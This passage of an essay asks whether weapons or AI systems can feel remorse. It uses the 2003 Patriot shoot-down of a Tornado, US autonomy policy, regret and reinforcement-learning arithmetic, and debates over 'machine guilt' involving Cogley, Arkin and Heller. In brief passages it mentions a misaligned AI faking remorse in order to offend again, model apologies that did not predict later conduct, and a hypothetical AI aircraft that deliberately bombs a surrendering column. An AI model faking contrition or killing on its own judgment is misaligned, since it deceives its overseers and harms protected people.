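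The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also blamed the planning of the return route, which did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and misleading instructions on flying without a working IFF. As the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament, no single cause was to blame.

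The Board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The RAF commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should come on for every type of failure. By May 2004, the ministry was implementing these recommendations. Most concerned British aircraft and procedures, because the RAF could change those itself. The RAF had to pass its findings on the Patriot's criteria and training to the Americans.

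### What the American task force found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance over the whole war. Patriots had also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18.

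The task force still judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements definitely succeeded, by a conservative standard, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units operating, the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody.

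The Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and better communication between air defence systems.

The encrypted IFF's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because the military had seen it in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that there had never been enough resolve to fix the problem. These findings bear on who might feel remorse. The soldiers at the console had followed their rules, so they are closer to Williams's blameless lorry driver than to the driver who neglected his brakes. If particular officials knew that the IFF was unreliable and put off the repair, they are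 more like the careless driver. According to the published summary, which does not identify any such officials, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents.

Human reviews can be slow. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, the British inquiry took about 12 months, while the second fatal shoot-down came 11 days after the first. But people can apply what they learn to quite different weapons. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, draws lessons from the Tornado's loss for a missile system Australia was about to introduce.

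### What US policy requires after a failure

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had no fixed revision schedule before then, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no updated text seems to be public, so the requirements below come from the 2023 version.

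The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Once a weapon is in use, the military must collect data on it as the Pentagon's director of testing instructs. Engineers must also test whether any later changes have weakened critical safety features.

The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. This requirement fits the Patriot case well, since the system was designed for heavy missile attacks but the Army was using it where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Before some autonomous weapons are deployed, senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

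A Patriot battery defending itself would probably not need this senior approval. The directive exempts weapons that defend staffed bases against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator can intervene and the targets are objects such as missiles rather than people. The general testing and monitoring requirements still apply.

Other military rules cover accidents and suspected violations of the laws of war, so the directive does not itself order an investigation after a wrongful strike. It also does not require a weapon to review its own actions. Under its ethical principles, people remain responsible for the use of AI and must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the accountability problems and other risks of autonomous weapons.

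Monitoring may also be weaker in practice than Pentagon guidelines recommend. The guidelines, from 2021, encourage continuous monitoring after deployment but are not binding. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

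Pressure to deploy weapons faster could make it harder to learn from accidents. In June 2026, US senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update of the directive could endanger American troops and their allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

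In September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, which also have to distinguish friendly from hostile aircraft. The memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It is unclear whether an accident that revealed an old risk in an unchanged weapon would justify a new review.

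The military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The phrase comes from a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Humans were also in the loop in Kuwait, where soldiers launched the missile themselves, but they had a minute to decide and had learned to trust the computer.

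### The same shot in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Patriot's computer assigns a probability of 0.98 to the track being a hostile missile and 0.02 to its being a friendly aircraft. Losses are measured in lives.

| Action | Hostile missile (0.98) | Friendly aircraft (0.02) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Hold fire | 5 | 0 | 4.90 |

After the battery fires, an automatic review can use the fact that the target was friendly only if somebody supplies it. On a radar screen, a destroyed Tornado might look much like a destroyed missile, since both tracks disappear. If nobody corrects the record, the system will count the shoot-down, which killed two people, as a successful interception with a loss of zero.

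Checking the prediction means subtracting the expected loss from the actual loss, which gives 2 − 0.04 = 1.96. This difference is disappointment, and it makes up most of Arkin's guilt variable. A high score has no effect unless engineers use it to trigger something, such as an alert to an investigator or a lock on the launcher.

A high score does not prove that the forecast was bad. The battery expected an average loss of 0.04 lives, but any single shot would kill either no one or two people. Even with perfect probabilities, one shot in 50 at such targets would hit a friendly aircraft and produce a score of 1.96.

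**Calculating regret.** In hindsight, firing led to a loss of 2 and holding fire would have led to a loss of 0, so the regret is 2 − 0 = 2. An analyst could instead judge the choice by the crew's beliefs at the time. Firing had an expected loss of 0.04 under those beliefs, and no available action had a lower one, so the regret is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.

Both numbers are correct. The zero means that the crew chose well if the computer's probabilities and the losses in the table were right. It rules out the explanation that the crew picked the action they themselves judged to be worse.

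The crew's zero regret on their own beliefs also depends on there being only two actions. The Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Suppose that waiting 20 seconds always revealed a friendly aircraft, but let through one missile in 250 that an immediate shot would have stopped. The expected loss from waiting would be 0.98 × 5 ÷ 250, or about 0.02, compared with about 0.04 for firing at once, so the crew's regret would rise to about 0.02. If waiting let through one missile in 100, its expected loss would be 0.049, which is more than that of firing at once, and the regret would return to zero.

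**Updating a learned value.** In reinforcement learning, a program can store a value for each action, which is an estimate of the reward it will bring. If we treat lives lost as negative rewards, the battery starts with values of −0.04 for firing and −4.90 for holding fire. After the shot, the program moves the value of firing part of the way towards the reward it received. With a learning rate of 0.01, it moves 1% of the way:

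−0.04 + 0.01 × [−2 − (−0.04)] = −0.04 − 0.0196 = −0.0596.

The number in square brackets, −1.96, is the result of the prediction check with its sign reversed, so the program learns from the same difference that the check measures. At the next alarm of this kind, the program compares −0.0596 with −4.90 and fires again.

A higher learning rate would not solve the problem. With a rate of 1, the value of firing would fall to −2, still well above −4.90, and it would stay there even if the program shot down a two-seat friendly aircraft at every alarm for a year. The program would therefore never try holding fire, and so never learn that doing so carried no penalty. It could explore by occasionally holding fire, but some of the targets might be real missiles.

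If the program received no report that the target was friendly, it would record a reward of zero, and the update would raise the value of firing from −0.04 to −0.0396 instead of lowering it.

A more capable program could learn different values for different radar tracks, and it might eventually recognise a returning Tornado. Engineers would do better to train it in a simulator, where they know what each track is and can score both actions without killing anyone. The regret bounds for such learning limit the total loss over many decisions, but they don't rule out a single fatal shot.

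**Asking for a written reflection.** Suppose a language model is given the battery's log and told that the target was a Tornado. It might write that it relied too heavily on the missing IFF reply, that two men died because of its decision, and that it is deeply sorry. The battery will behave as before unless somebody acts on the text, adds it to the information used for later decisions, or retrains the model.

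The reflection could still be more useful to an investigator than any of the numbers. If the log showed that the battery had no codes for the unencrypted IFF, the reflection might include this. The model might also produce a convincing but wrong explanation, and it could not find the Tornado's power failure in the battery's log. A model with access to the aircraft's data recorder and maintenance records could do more, but investigators would still have to check its conclusions against the wreckage.

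### Why the numbers do not locate the mistake

Suppose two batteries both assign a probability of 0.98 to a hostile missile. The first is accurate, and this is the one case in 50 when the target is friendly. The second uses criteria so broad that most of its alarms come from friendly aircraft. After each battery shoots down a Tornado, the prediction check gives 1.96 for both, the regrets are 2 and 0 for both, and both programs lower the value of firing to −0.0596. Even with all these numbers, an engineer could not tell which battery had a faulty classifier and which had been unlucky, because the numbers depend only on the stated probabilities, the losses, the learning rate and the outcome.

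To find the fault, the engineer has to compare the stated probability with the outcomes of many alarms. The engineer can do this without more deaths by replaying recorded radar tracks of friendly aircraft and counting how many meet the criteria.

Suppose that in 2003 one of every 1,000 coalition sorties triggered an alarm, and so did all nine ballistic missiles. (For simplicity, this treats the Patriot's two kinds of missile alarm as one.) There would be 41 false alarms and 9 true ones, so the probability of a hostile missile after an alarm would be 9 out of 50, or 0.18. Firing would have an expected loss of 0.82 × 2 = 1.64, compared with 0.18 × 5 = 0.90 for holding fire. On the same assumptions about losses, the battery should have held fire.

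This comparison could show that the classifier was overconfident without showing why. An engineer might narrow the criteria and never discover that the Tornado's IFF had failed, that the battery lacked the other codes, or that the return route passed within the battery's range. The Board found these causes because it could question witnesses and examine equipment that did not belong to the battery.

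### How the five reviews compare

The last column refers to the five conditions for remorse: a past act of one's own, a wrong done to someone, persistence after the lesson has been learned, an urge to admit the wrong and repair it, and pain.

| Review | What it needs | What it changes | Conditions for remorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry by people | Wreckage, recordings, witnesses and written procedures | Equipment, training and rules, if commanders accept the findings | The people responsible could meet all five, but the inquiry does not require any of them |
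| Prediction check | The expected loss and the actual loss | Nothing, unless engineers connect it to an alert or a lock | Partly the first, because it scores the weapon's own shot |
| Regret calculation | The losses of other actions and, for the second version, the beliefs at the time | Nothing, unless somebody acts on the result | Partly the first, for the same reason |
| Reinforcement-learning update | The stored value and a reward for the shot | The value of firing, but not the next choice in this example | Partly the first, until the shot becomes part of a running value |
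| Language model's reflection | A written account of the shot | Nothing, unless somebody uses the text | It can describe the first, second and fourth, but the text does not show that the model meets them |

The inquiry's place in this table is not a criticism of it. An excellent investigator can find every cause of an accident without feeling remorse, and usually has no reason to feel it, because someone else caused the deaths. Investigators should be independent of the people whose conduct they examine.

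People have also responded to the Tornado's loss without trying to find its cause. The Royal Air Force describes a memorial ceremony at which an officer read out words from the families of Main and Williams, with an American wing commander present. The people there were remembering the two men, though this was not necessarily an expression of remorse either.

### What an engineer would build

An engineer would probably start with the prediction check, because it needs only a forecast and a confirmed outcome and could alert every battery using the same software on the day of the accident. The check can't distinguish a bad forecast from bad luck, but that matters less here because any shot that kills a friendly crew deserves an investigation. It would have been most useful in the 11 days between the two fatal shoot-downs, when the British inquiry had barely begun.

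The engineer would have to decide what happens after an alert. Turning off every Patriot would have left troops exposed to ballistic missiles. Disabling only the response to anti-radiation missiles would have preserved that protection, but it would not have saved the Navy pilot, whose aircraft the system classified as a ballistic missile. A better response might be to require confirmation from headquarters before any further launch, unless an attack left no time for it. Even this could have been difficult in 2003, because some batteries had poor communications.

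The engineer would also record enough data to replay the event and test the classifier on friendly aircraft. Regret is useful at this stage for comparing firing rules, such as firing at once or waiting 20 seconds. An engineer can run both rules on thousands of recorded tracks and choose the one that results in fewer deaths.

Reinforcement learning should also take place in the simulator, with a test of the finished program before anyone deploys it. If the battery changed its own values after every shot, its owners could not be sure that the weapon in the field was still the one they had tested. They would also struggle to meet the directive's requirement to test later changes. In this example, the update would not have prevented the next mistake either.

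A language model could help investigators search logs and suggest explanations for them to check. The engineer would have no reason to train it to sound remorseful, especially since some models' apologies in the prisoner's dilemma poorly predicted what they did next.

### Whether adding remorse would make the weapon safer

A designer who wanted the battery to do more than correct errors could use the five conditions for remorse as a rough specification, although some are much easier to build than others.

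To meet the first condition, the battery would need a lasting record connecting this launch with the deaths of these two men, and it would need to identify the launch as its own. Engineers can build such a record, and it would make the weapon safer if nobody in the chain of command could alter or delete it. Investigators could then reconstruct what the battery detected and what its operators saw.

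The fourth condition requires an urge to admit what happened and repair it. The designer could program the battery to send its record to an independent investigator, even if its commanders would rather keep the accident quiet. This would also improve safety, because people can only correct faults they know about. But a sealed recorder with a transmitter could do the same, and nobody would take that as a sign of remorse. Making amends to the families would require much more than a report, and the battery has nothing of its own to give them.

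Making a battery recognise that it has wronged someone is much harder. It would have to understand what it owed the two men and distinguish a wrong from an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The Board took a year to establish the causes, and its list of contributory factors does not settle who, if anyone, wronged the crew. A weapon that could make such judgements reliably might be safer, mainly because it could use the same understanding before it fired.

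A permanent penalty for firing could make the battery more dangerous. Suppose the designer adds one to the expected loss of firing after the battery kills the Tornado's crew. For the battery to hold fire at another alarm with a 0.98 probability of being a real missile, the penalty would have to be greater than 4.90 − 0.04 = 4.86. If that probability is accurate, holding fire would lead to an average of 4.86 more deaths per alarm than firing.

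If the correct probability is only 0.18, holding fire would save an average of 1.64 − 0.90 = 0.74 lives per alarm. But the designer could get the same benefit by correcting the probability, without making the battery hesitate when the evidence of a missile is strong. The memory of the two deaths could persist without affecting the decision to fire, but then it would not endanger the troops or protect the next aircrew.

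Nobody knows how to build a missile battery that feels pain, or how to check whether an attempt had worked. If a designer did succeed, the army would own a weapon that could suffer, but the pain would not help it distinguish an aircraft such as a Tornado from a missile.

Lasting remorse might have been more useful among the people responsible for the IFF. The military had seen it fail in exercises before the war, when the failures could still seem like a minor technical problem. The task force found that despite many warnings, too few people had been determined to fix it. After the deaths of Main, Williams and White, an official who had postponed the repair and felt remorse would have had a strong motive to admit the delay and keep pressing for a solution.

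## The argument for blaming robots that have "machine guilt"

American soldiers launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado, so investigators knew whose decision to examine. If a military robot chose its own target and committed a war crime, a court might have nobody it could justly punish. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that future military robots will need a state he calls "machine guilt". He thinks a robot with this state could deserve blame, and even a kind of punishment, without feeling anything.

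### The surrendering column

Cogley responds to Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots". Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or because it meant to frighten the enemy soldiers who were watching. No such reason justifies the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

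Sparrow considers three candidates for punishment and rejects them all. The programmers don't deserve it if they took reasonable care and warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer doesn't deserve it if the system really chooses its own targets, because her orders did not determine what it would do. Cogley suggests that she might have sent it only to observe. As for the machine, Sparrow thinks that punishing something makes sense only if it can suffer and its suffering would weigh on our conscience if it turned out to be innocent. Even if engineers could build such a machine, using it would defeat the army's purpose, which was to avoid sending beings whose suffering matters.

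According to this argument, deploying the weapon is unjust because nobody would deserve punishment for its crimes. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that somebody accept responsibility for their deaths.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would judge the aircraft as an engineering product. In their view, an army may use such robots if they endanger civilians less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows. Nobody is to blame if a bridge correctly designed for the worst storm in 500 years collapses in a worse one. Cogley accepts this standard for today's weapons and those likely to come soon, but not for machines that can make moral choices. Suppose an army trains a new battalion so well that it endangers fewer civilians than any before it. If one of its soldiers then murders a prisoner, the battalion's good average doesn't settle whether he deserves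 punishment.

### Why a useful robot would need machine guilt

Cogley starts with what a robot would need in order to work well among people:

1. It can't rely on fixed rules, because people behave in too many unexpected ways. Even self-checkout machines in supermarkets need an employee nearby.
2. It will make mistakes, so it has to learn from them.
3. People learn how to behave partly from criticism and the threat of rejection. The robot must therefore be able to interpret blame and respond to it.
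4. It needs an internal state that turns blame into better choices.

A robot has machine guilt when it represents an act as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and uses both to change how it rates its future options. Cogley doesn't mind whether anyone considers this real guilt.

Cogley admits that such robots are a long way off but sees no reason they should be impossible. A chess program can learn from experience to protect its king, without a programmer writing a rule for every position. Noah Goodall has proposed a similar approach for driverless cars. People would score recordings and simulations of crashes by how morally acceptable each outcome was, and a neural network would learn from the scores. Cogley would use recordings of battles.

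Cogley also assumes that these robots cannot feel pain, because engineers can leave out the mechanisms that produce it, and that they understand only their own field of work. A robot might, for example, learn to tell combatants from civilians but not students from professors. Such a robot would have little or no moral standing of its own, so an army could send it into danger in place of a soldier. Cogley thus avoids Sparrow's worry about putting beings that can suffer at risk.

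### From correcting errors to deserving blame

The next part of the argument depends on Cogley's view that someone deserves blame when blaming them can properly serve its purpose. One purpose is to judge an act as wrong, which is appropriate for anyone who has done wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong. A robot with machine guilt could tell its critics that it had done wrong and was changing its ratings, so Cogley concludes that it could deserve blame in both senses.

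Punishment is harder, because by definition it harms the offender. Cogley therefore writes "punishment*", with an asterisk, for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. People defend human punishment on the grounds that it deters crime, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches a lesson. If it does, he thinks punishment* could too. Human offenders may need the pain of guilt to learn, but the robot would learn without it, which he sees as an advantage. If we would miss the pain because we enjoy making offenders suffer, he thinks that should make us doubt our own practice of punishment.

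Cogley gives two versions of Sparrow's case, and comparing them shows where the argument is weakest. In one, the aircraft fails to perceive that all the soldiers are surrendering. (If some were still fighting, it would not have to stop.) In the other, it knows they are surrendering but bombs them anyway, because other enemy troops recently faked a surrender and then attacked. Only the second version looks like a crime, but machine guilt would work the same way in both. The robot would mark the attack as wrong, register how serious it was, and revise its ratings.

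The difference is in what the robot could recognise before it dropped the bombs, and we can learn little about that from its ability to improve afterwards. Cogley's separate answer is that the robot acts on beliefs and values that it has learned and can revise. But these values come from the scores that people gave during training. Suppose the trainers reversed the scores, so that every accepted surrender counted as a serious wrong. After sparing one column, the robot would mark its mercy as wrong and bomb the next, with all three parts of its machine guilt working perfectly.

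A defender of Cogley could reply that soldiers also learn right and wrong from other people's approval and criticism. Children who grow up among brutal people often become brutal, and we still blame them as adults. If a soldier's advantage is that he can question his training, engineers could try to build that ability into robots too. A robot might compare the reversed scores with everything else it had learned and reject them. If the critic says that the robot is still only following its training, he needs to explain what the soldier does beyond following his genes and upbringing. Courts convict a soldier of murder based on what he knew and what he could have done, without checking that he is capable of painful remorse.

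The reply shows that a robot's lack of remorse would not by itself excuse it. But the robot would need more than machine guilt, because it must also be able to judge whether criticism is fair. That probably requires a much broader understanding of human life than Cogley's specialised robot has. The broader that understanding is, the less sure we can be that the robot has no moral standing, which brings back Sparrow's worry about sending such beings to war.

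Cogley also asks why anyone should punish* the robot when they could tell it that it had done wrong. He concedes that a good design might make punishment* unnecessary for teaching it, but he still thinks punishment* would show our enemies that we take their lives seriously. The families of the dead soldiers might disagree, because armies scrap aircraft for many reasons, and engineers could copy the software into a replacement first.

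He thinks it would be wrong to deploy a robot among innocent people if it couldn't recognise their innocence or couldn't learn from its mistakes. This is his most practical conclusion, and it doesn't depend on blaming robots.

### How a variable acquires a conscience

Claims about guilty machines can grow in four steps. First, an engineer names a variable "guilt". Second, someone describes the machine as feeling guilty. Third, someone credits it with a conscience. Fourth, people trust the machine more as a result, or blame it instead of the people who built and used it.

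Arkin's team took the first step openly, with a footnote disclaiming any human sense of guilt. In December 2009, the New York Times Magazine included the project in its "Year in Ideas" issue under the title "Guilty Robots". Wallach and Allen (2009) reproduce the item in *Guilty Robots make it into the NYT Magazine's Year in Ideas*. The title was unqualified, but the item's writer, Dara Kerr, gave the robots only "something akin to emotions" and explained that algorithms calculate the level of guilt. She also wrote that the robots "may refuse to fight altogether", which sounds like a decision of conscience, although the software disables the weapons when guilt reaches a set total.

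Zyga (2012), in *How to make ethical robots*, was similarly careful, putting "feel" in quotation marks and offering "produce" as an alternative. But she also reported that the robot's guilt arises when it violates the governor's ethical constraints or when a human criticises it. In the team's worked example, the helicopter violated no constraint, and its guilt came mostly from a bad forecast. A reader could therefore understand that the robot had no real feelings and still think the number measured wrongdoing.

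Neither article used the word "conscience", but Arkin had used it, in quotation marks, in his 2009 report to the Army. So claims do not always get stronger with each retelling, and journalists are not always the ones who inflate them.

To support his claim that engineers could build robots that respond to moral considerations, Cogley cites Arkin's software as a rudimentary system that uses "moral emotions like guilt". But the helicopter does not have machine guilt by Cogley's own definition, because it loses weapons without changing how it rates future actions. Using the word "guilt" for both makes the helicopter look more like an early version of Cogley's robot than it is.

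People may blame robots even if engineers do nothing to encourage it. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Participants had to find seven items, and the researchers made sure that everyone found more, but Robovie told them they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% of the participants held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody would have held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, so most participants held a machine partly responsible for what its operators had done.

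Cogley uses this result to answer John Danaher, who worries that when a robot causes harm and people have no satisfying target for punishment, they will look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer. If people are willing to blame the robot, they may be less inclined to scapegoat a person. But the robot could itself become the scapegoat, and an army that had deployed it carelessly would have good reason to encourage this.

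### Guilt as a cost in a simulation

In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) use "guilt" for a penalty that a software agent imposes on itself. They asked whether such agents could survive among others that never penalize themselves. A journal published the study in July 2025, and Science News covered it under the headline "Can AI 'feel' guilt?"

The agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each gains 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. Each agent has a guilt level that rises by one whenever it defects. "Emotional" agents can't tolerate any guilt, so they must immediately give up points to bring the level back down, while "unemotional" agents can tolerate any level and never give up points.

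Emotional agents with non-social guilt lose points for guilt whatever their partner does. Those with social guilt lose none if their partner is defecting without guilt, but finding this out takes effort, which also loses them points. The table gives the total scores under these rules if each unit of guilt subtracts 1 point and each check on a partner subtracts 0.1.

| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a guiltless defector | What that defector gains |
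|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Always defects, without guilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt, then cooperates | 8 | −10 | 18 |
| Social guilt, then cooperates | 7.9 | −1 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt, but keeps defecting | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Social guilt, but keeps defecting | −11 | −1 | 0 |

When two agents with social guilt play each other, both defect in the first round and lose 1.1 points each, then cooperate and gain 9 from the remaining rounds. Against a guiltless defector, such an agent loses only the points it uses to check whether its opponent feels guilt. An agent with non-social guilt starts cooperating after one round, and the defector exploits it in the other nine.

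Agents then tend to copy higher-scoring agents' strategies. When everyone in a population of 100 played everyone else, non-social guilt died out. Social guilt spread if checking deducted few points, and it did best when guilt deducted about as many points as cooperating, which is 1 here. If guilt deducts only 0.5, an agent can keep defecting against a cooperating partner, gain 18 points, lose 5 to guilt and keep 13, so guilt doesn't deter exploitation. If guilt deducts much more than 1, guilt-prone agents score higher by cooperating from the start, and guiltless defectors exploit them.

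Guilt did better when agents played only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbours, social guilt dominated when guilt deducted about 1 to 8 points and checking deducted no more than 0.1. When the researchers doubled the benefit of cooperation, agents that always cooperated often took over. In networks where a few agents had many connections, even non-social guilt became common at this higher benefit, because similar agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors.

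The researchers allow for apologies in their general account, but in these simulations a guilty agent only punishes itself, and neither the victim nor anyone else receives the points it gives up. Social guilt would also be a poor guide for Sparrow's aircraft. An agent with social guilt doesn't punish itself for defecting against a partner that defects without guilt, which is sensible in a repeated game. But an aircraft that treated the whole enemy army as one such partner could bomb the column without guilt because other troops had faked a surrender, even though the soldiers under the white flags would still have had a right to surrender.

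Science News put "feel" in quotation marks, explained that guilt was a self-imposed penalty, and noted that the simulations did not model how guilt might first arise. It also said the agents could not feel guilt "as richly as humans do", which could suggest they felt it a little. The researchers go further, calling the agents "emotional" and introducing the study with the idea of machines that can "repent".

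Cimpeanu told the magazine that people may find it easier to trust an agent that seems to think as they do. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who has also used game theory to study the evolution of guilt, warned against drawing strong conclusions from one set of simulations. She asked what would count as a verifiable loss for an AI, since a chatbot loses nothing by apologizing, and a badly aligned system might fake remorse so it could offend again. The model supports her caution, because guilt helps its agents cooperate when they lose something by it and their partners can detect it. A machine's apology may lack both features.

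### Whether a weapon's lack of remorse matters

One could object to autonomous weapons for lacking a conscience even if nobody claimed they had one. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects this objection in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), where he discusses the view that killing is ethical only if the killer can suffer for it psychologically. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, for example, think humanity loses something when no soldier bears the psychological burden of a death.

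Heller replies that soldiers in a firefight are mostly trying to survive, and few stop to think about what killing means. Some who kill from a distance may not feel the burden later, either. He cites studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat, and one operator who compared killing people to "squashing an ant". He adds that somebody programs or activates every autonomous weapon, and that this person can feel the burden of what it does.

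The trauma studies are weak evidence about remorse, since a man can believe for thirty years that he wronged somebody and never have a flashback. Heller's point about the person who activates the weapon is better, because the officer who approved the drone strike could feel remorse even if software chose the truck.

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, worry about what happens to that officer. They begin with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Defenders of autonomous weapons often point out that machines don't kill out of rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who thought people's inhibitions against violence weaken when an authority approves it, when it becomes routine, and when they stop seeing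 the victims as human. Autonomous weapons could strengthen all three effects, because operators defer to the computer, concentrate on procedure and see people as data.

Renic and Schwarz quote Barack Obama's admission that the machinery of the US drone programme had become too easy, and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that it was not target practice. Humans often fail to recognise when they should stop, but Renic and Schwarz object that autonomous weapons cannot do so at all.

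The two sides answered each other in May 2025. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that critics romanticize soldiers. They argue that killing has a moral weight that no machine can understand or bear. They also question Heller's evidence. He had cited a scanner that identifies weapons with nearly 95% certainty, but the figure came from a promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

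Bo (2025) also replied to Heller, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. According to Heller, she argues that the errors of machines and soldiers are hard to compare when we lack good statistics on the soldiers.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that his case depends on results. He would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the state could show that the weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. If they never meet it anywhere, he says, he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But he asks why a machine that cannot grasp the value of life must cause more violence, and what the moral objection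 would be if its errors killed fewer civilians.

None of them argues specifically about remorse, but their dispute helps show where it matters. If soldiers would kill thirty civilians in an operation and a weapon would kill ten, the weapon's inability to feel remorse seems a poor reason to let twenty more civilians die. Eatherly's guilt did not save anyone in Hiroshima. Somebody still has to be troubled enough by the ten deaths to ask whether there could have been fewer, but that can be a person rather than the weapon.

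Schwarz and Renic give a reason to fear that nobody will feel remorse. They cite a report on a US targeting system in which a human approves as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. People feel remorse for particular things they have done, and an operator working at that speed may be unable to remember which approvals led to which deaths, or to think of them as her own decisions. An army could lose human remorse this way long before anyone built a machine to replace it.

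### What each mechanism supports

A maker can defend a strong claim about each of these systems without mentioning a conscience. The table gives the strongest such claim for each system that the evidence or the argument supports.

| Mechanism | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Hedge and similar learners | Over many decisions, it will do almost as well on average as the best single rule on its list. |
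| The regret totals in poker programs | It records how much better its alternatives would have done, and this changes how it plays. |
| Arkin's guilt variable | It loses its weapons in stages after strikes that do more damage than it predicted. |
| Self-imposed costs in simulated agents | Under some conditions, agents that penalise themselves for defecting can survive and make cooperation more common. |
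| Emotion vectors in a language model | It represents the concept of guilt, and similar representations of other emotions affect what it does. |
| Cogley's machine guilt, if anyone builds it | It treats some acts as wrong, responds to criticism and changes its conduct. If it could also judge whether the criticism was fair, it might deserve blame. |

Only the last of these would give anyone a reason to blame the machine. For the weapons armies have now, even Cogley would use the engineering standard of whether people made the risk as low as they could.
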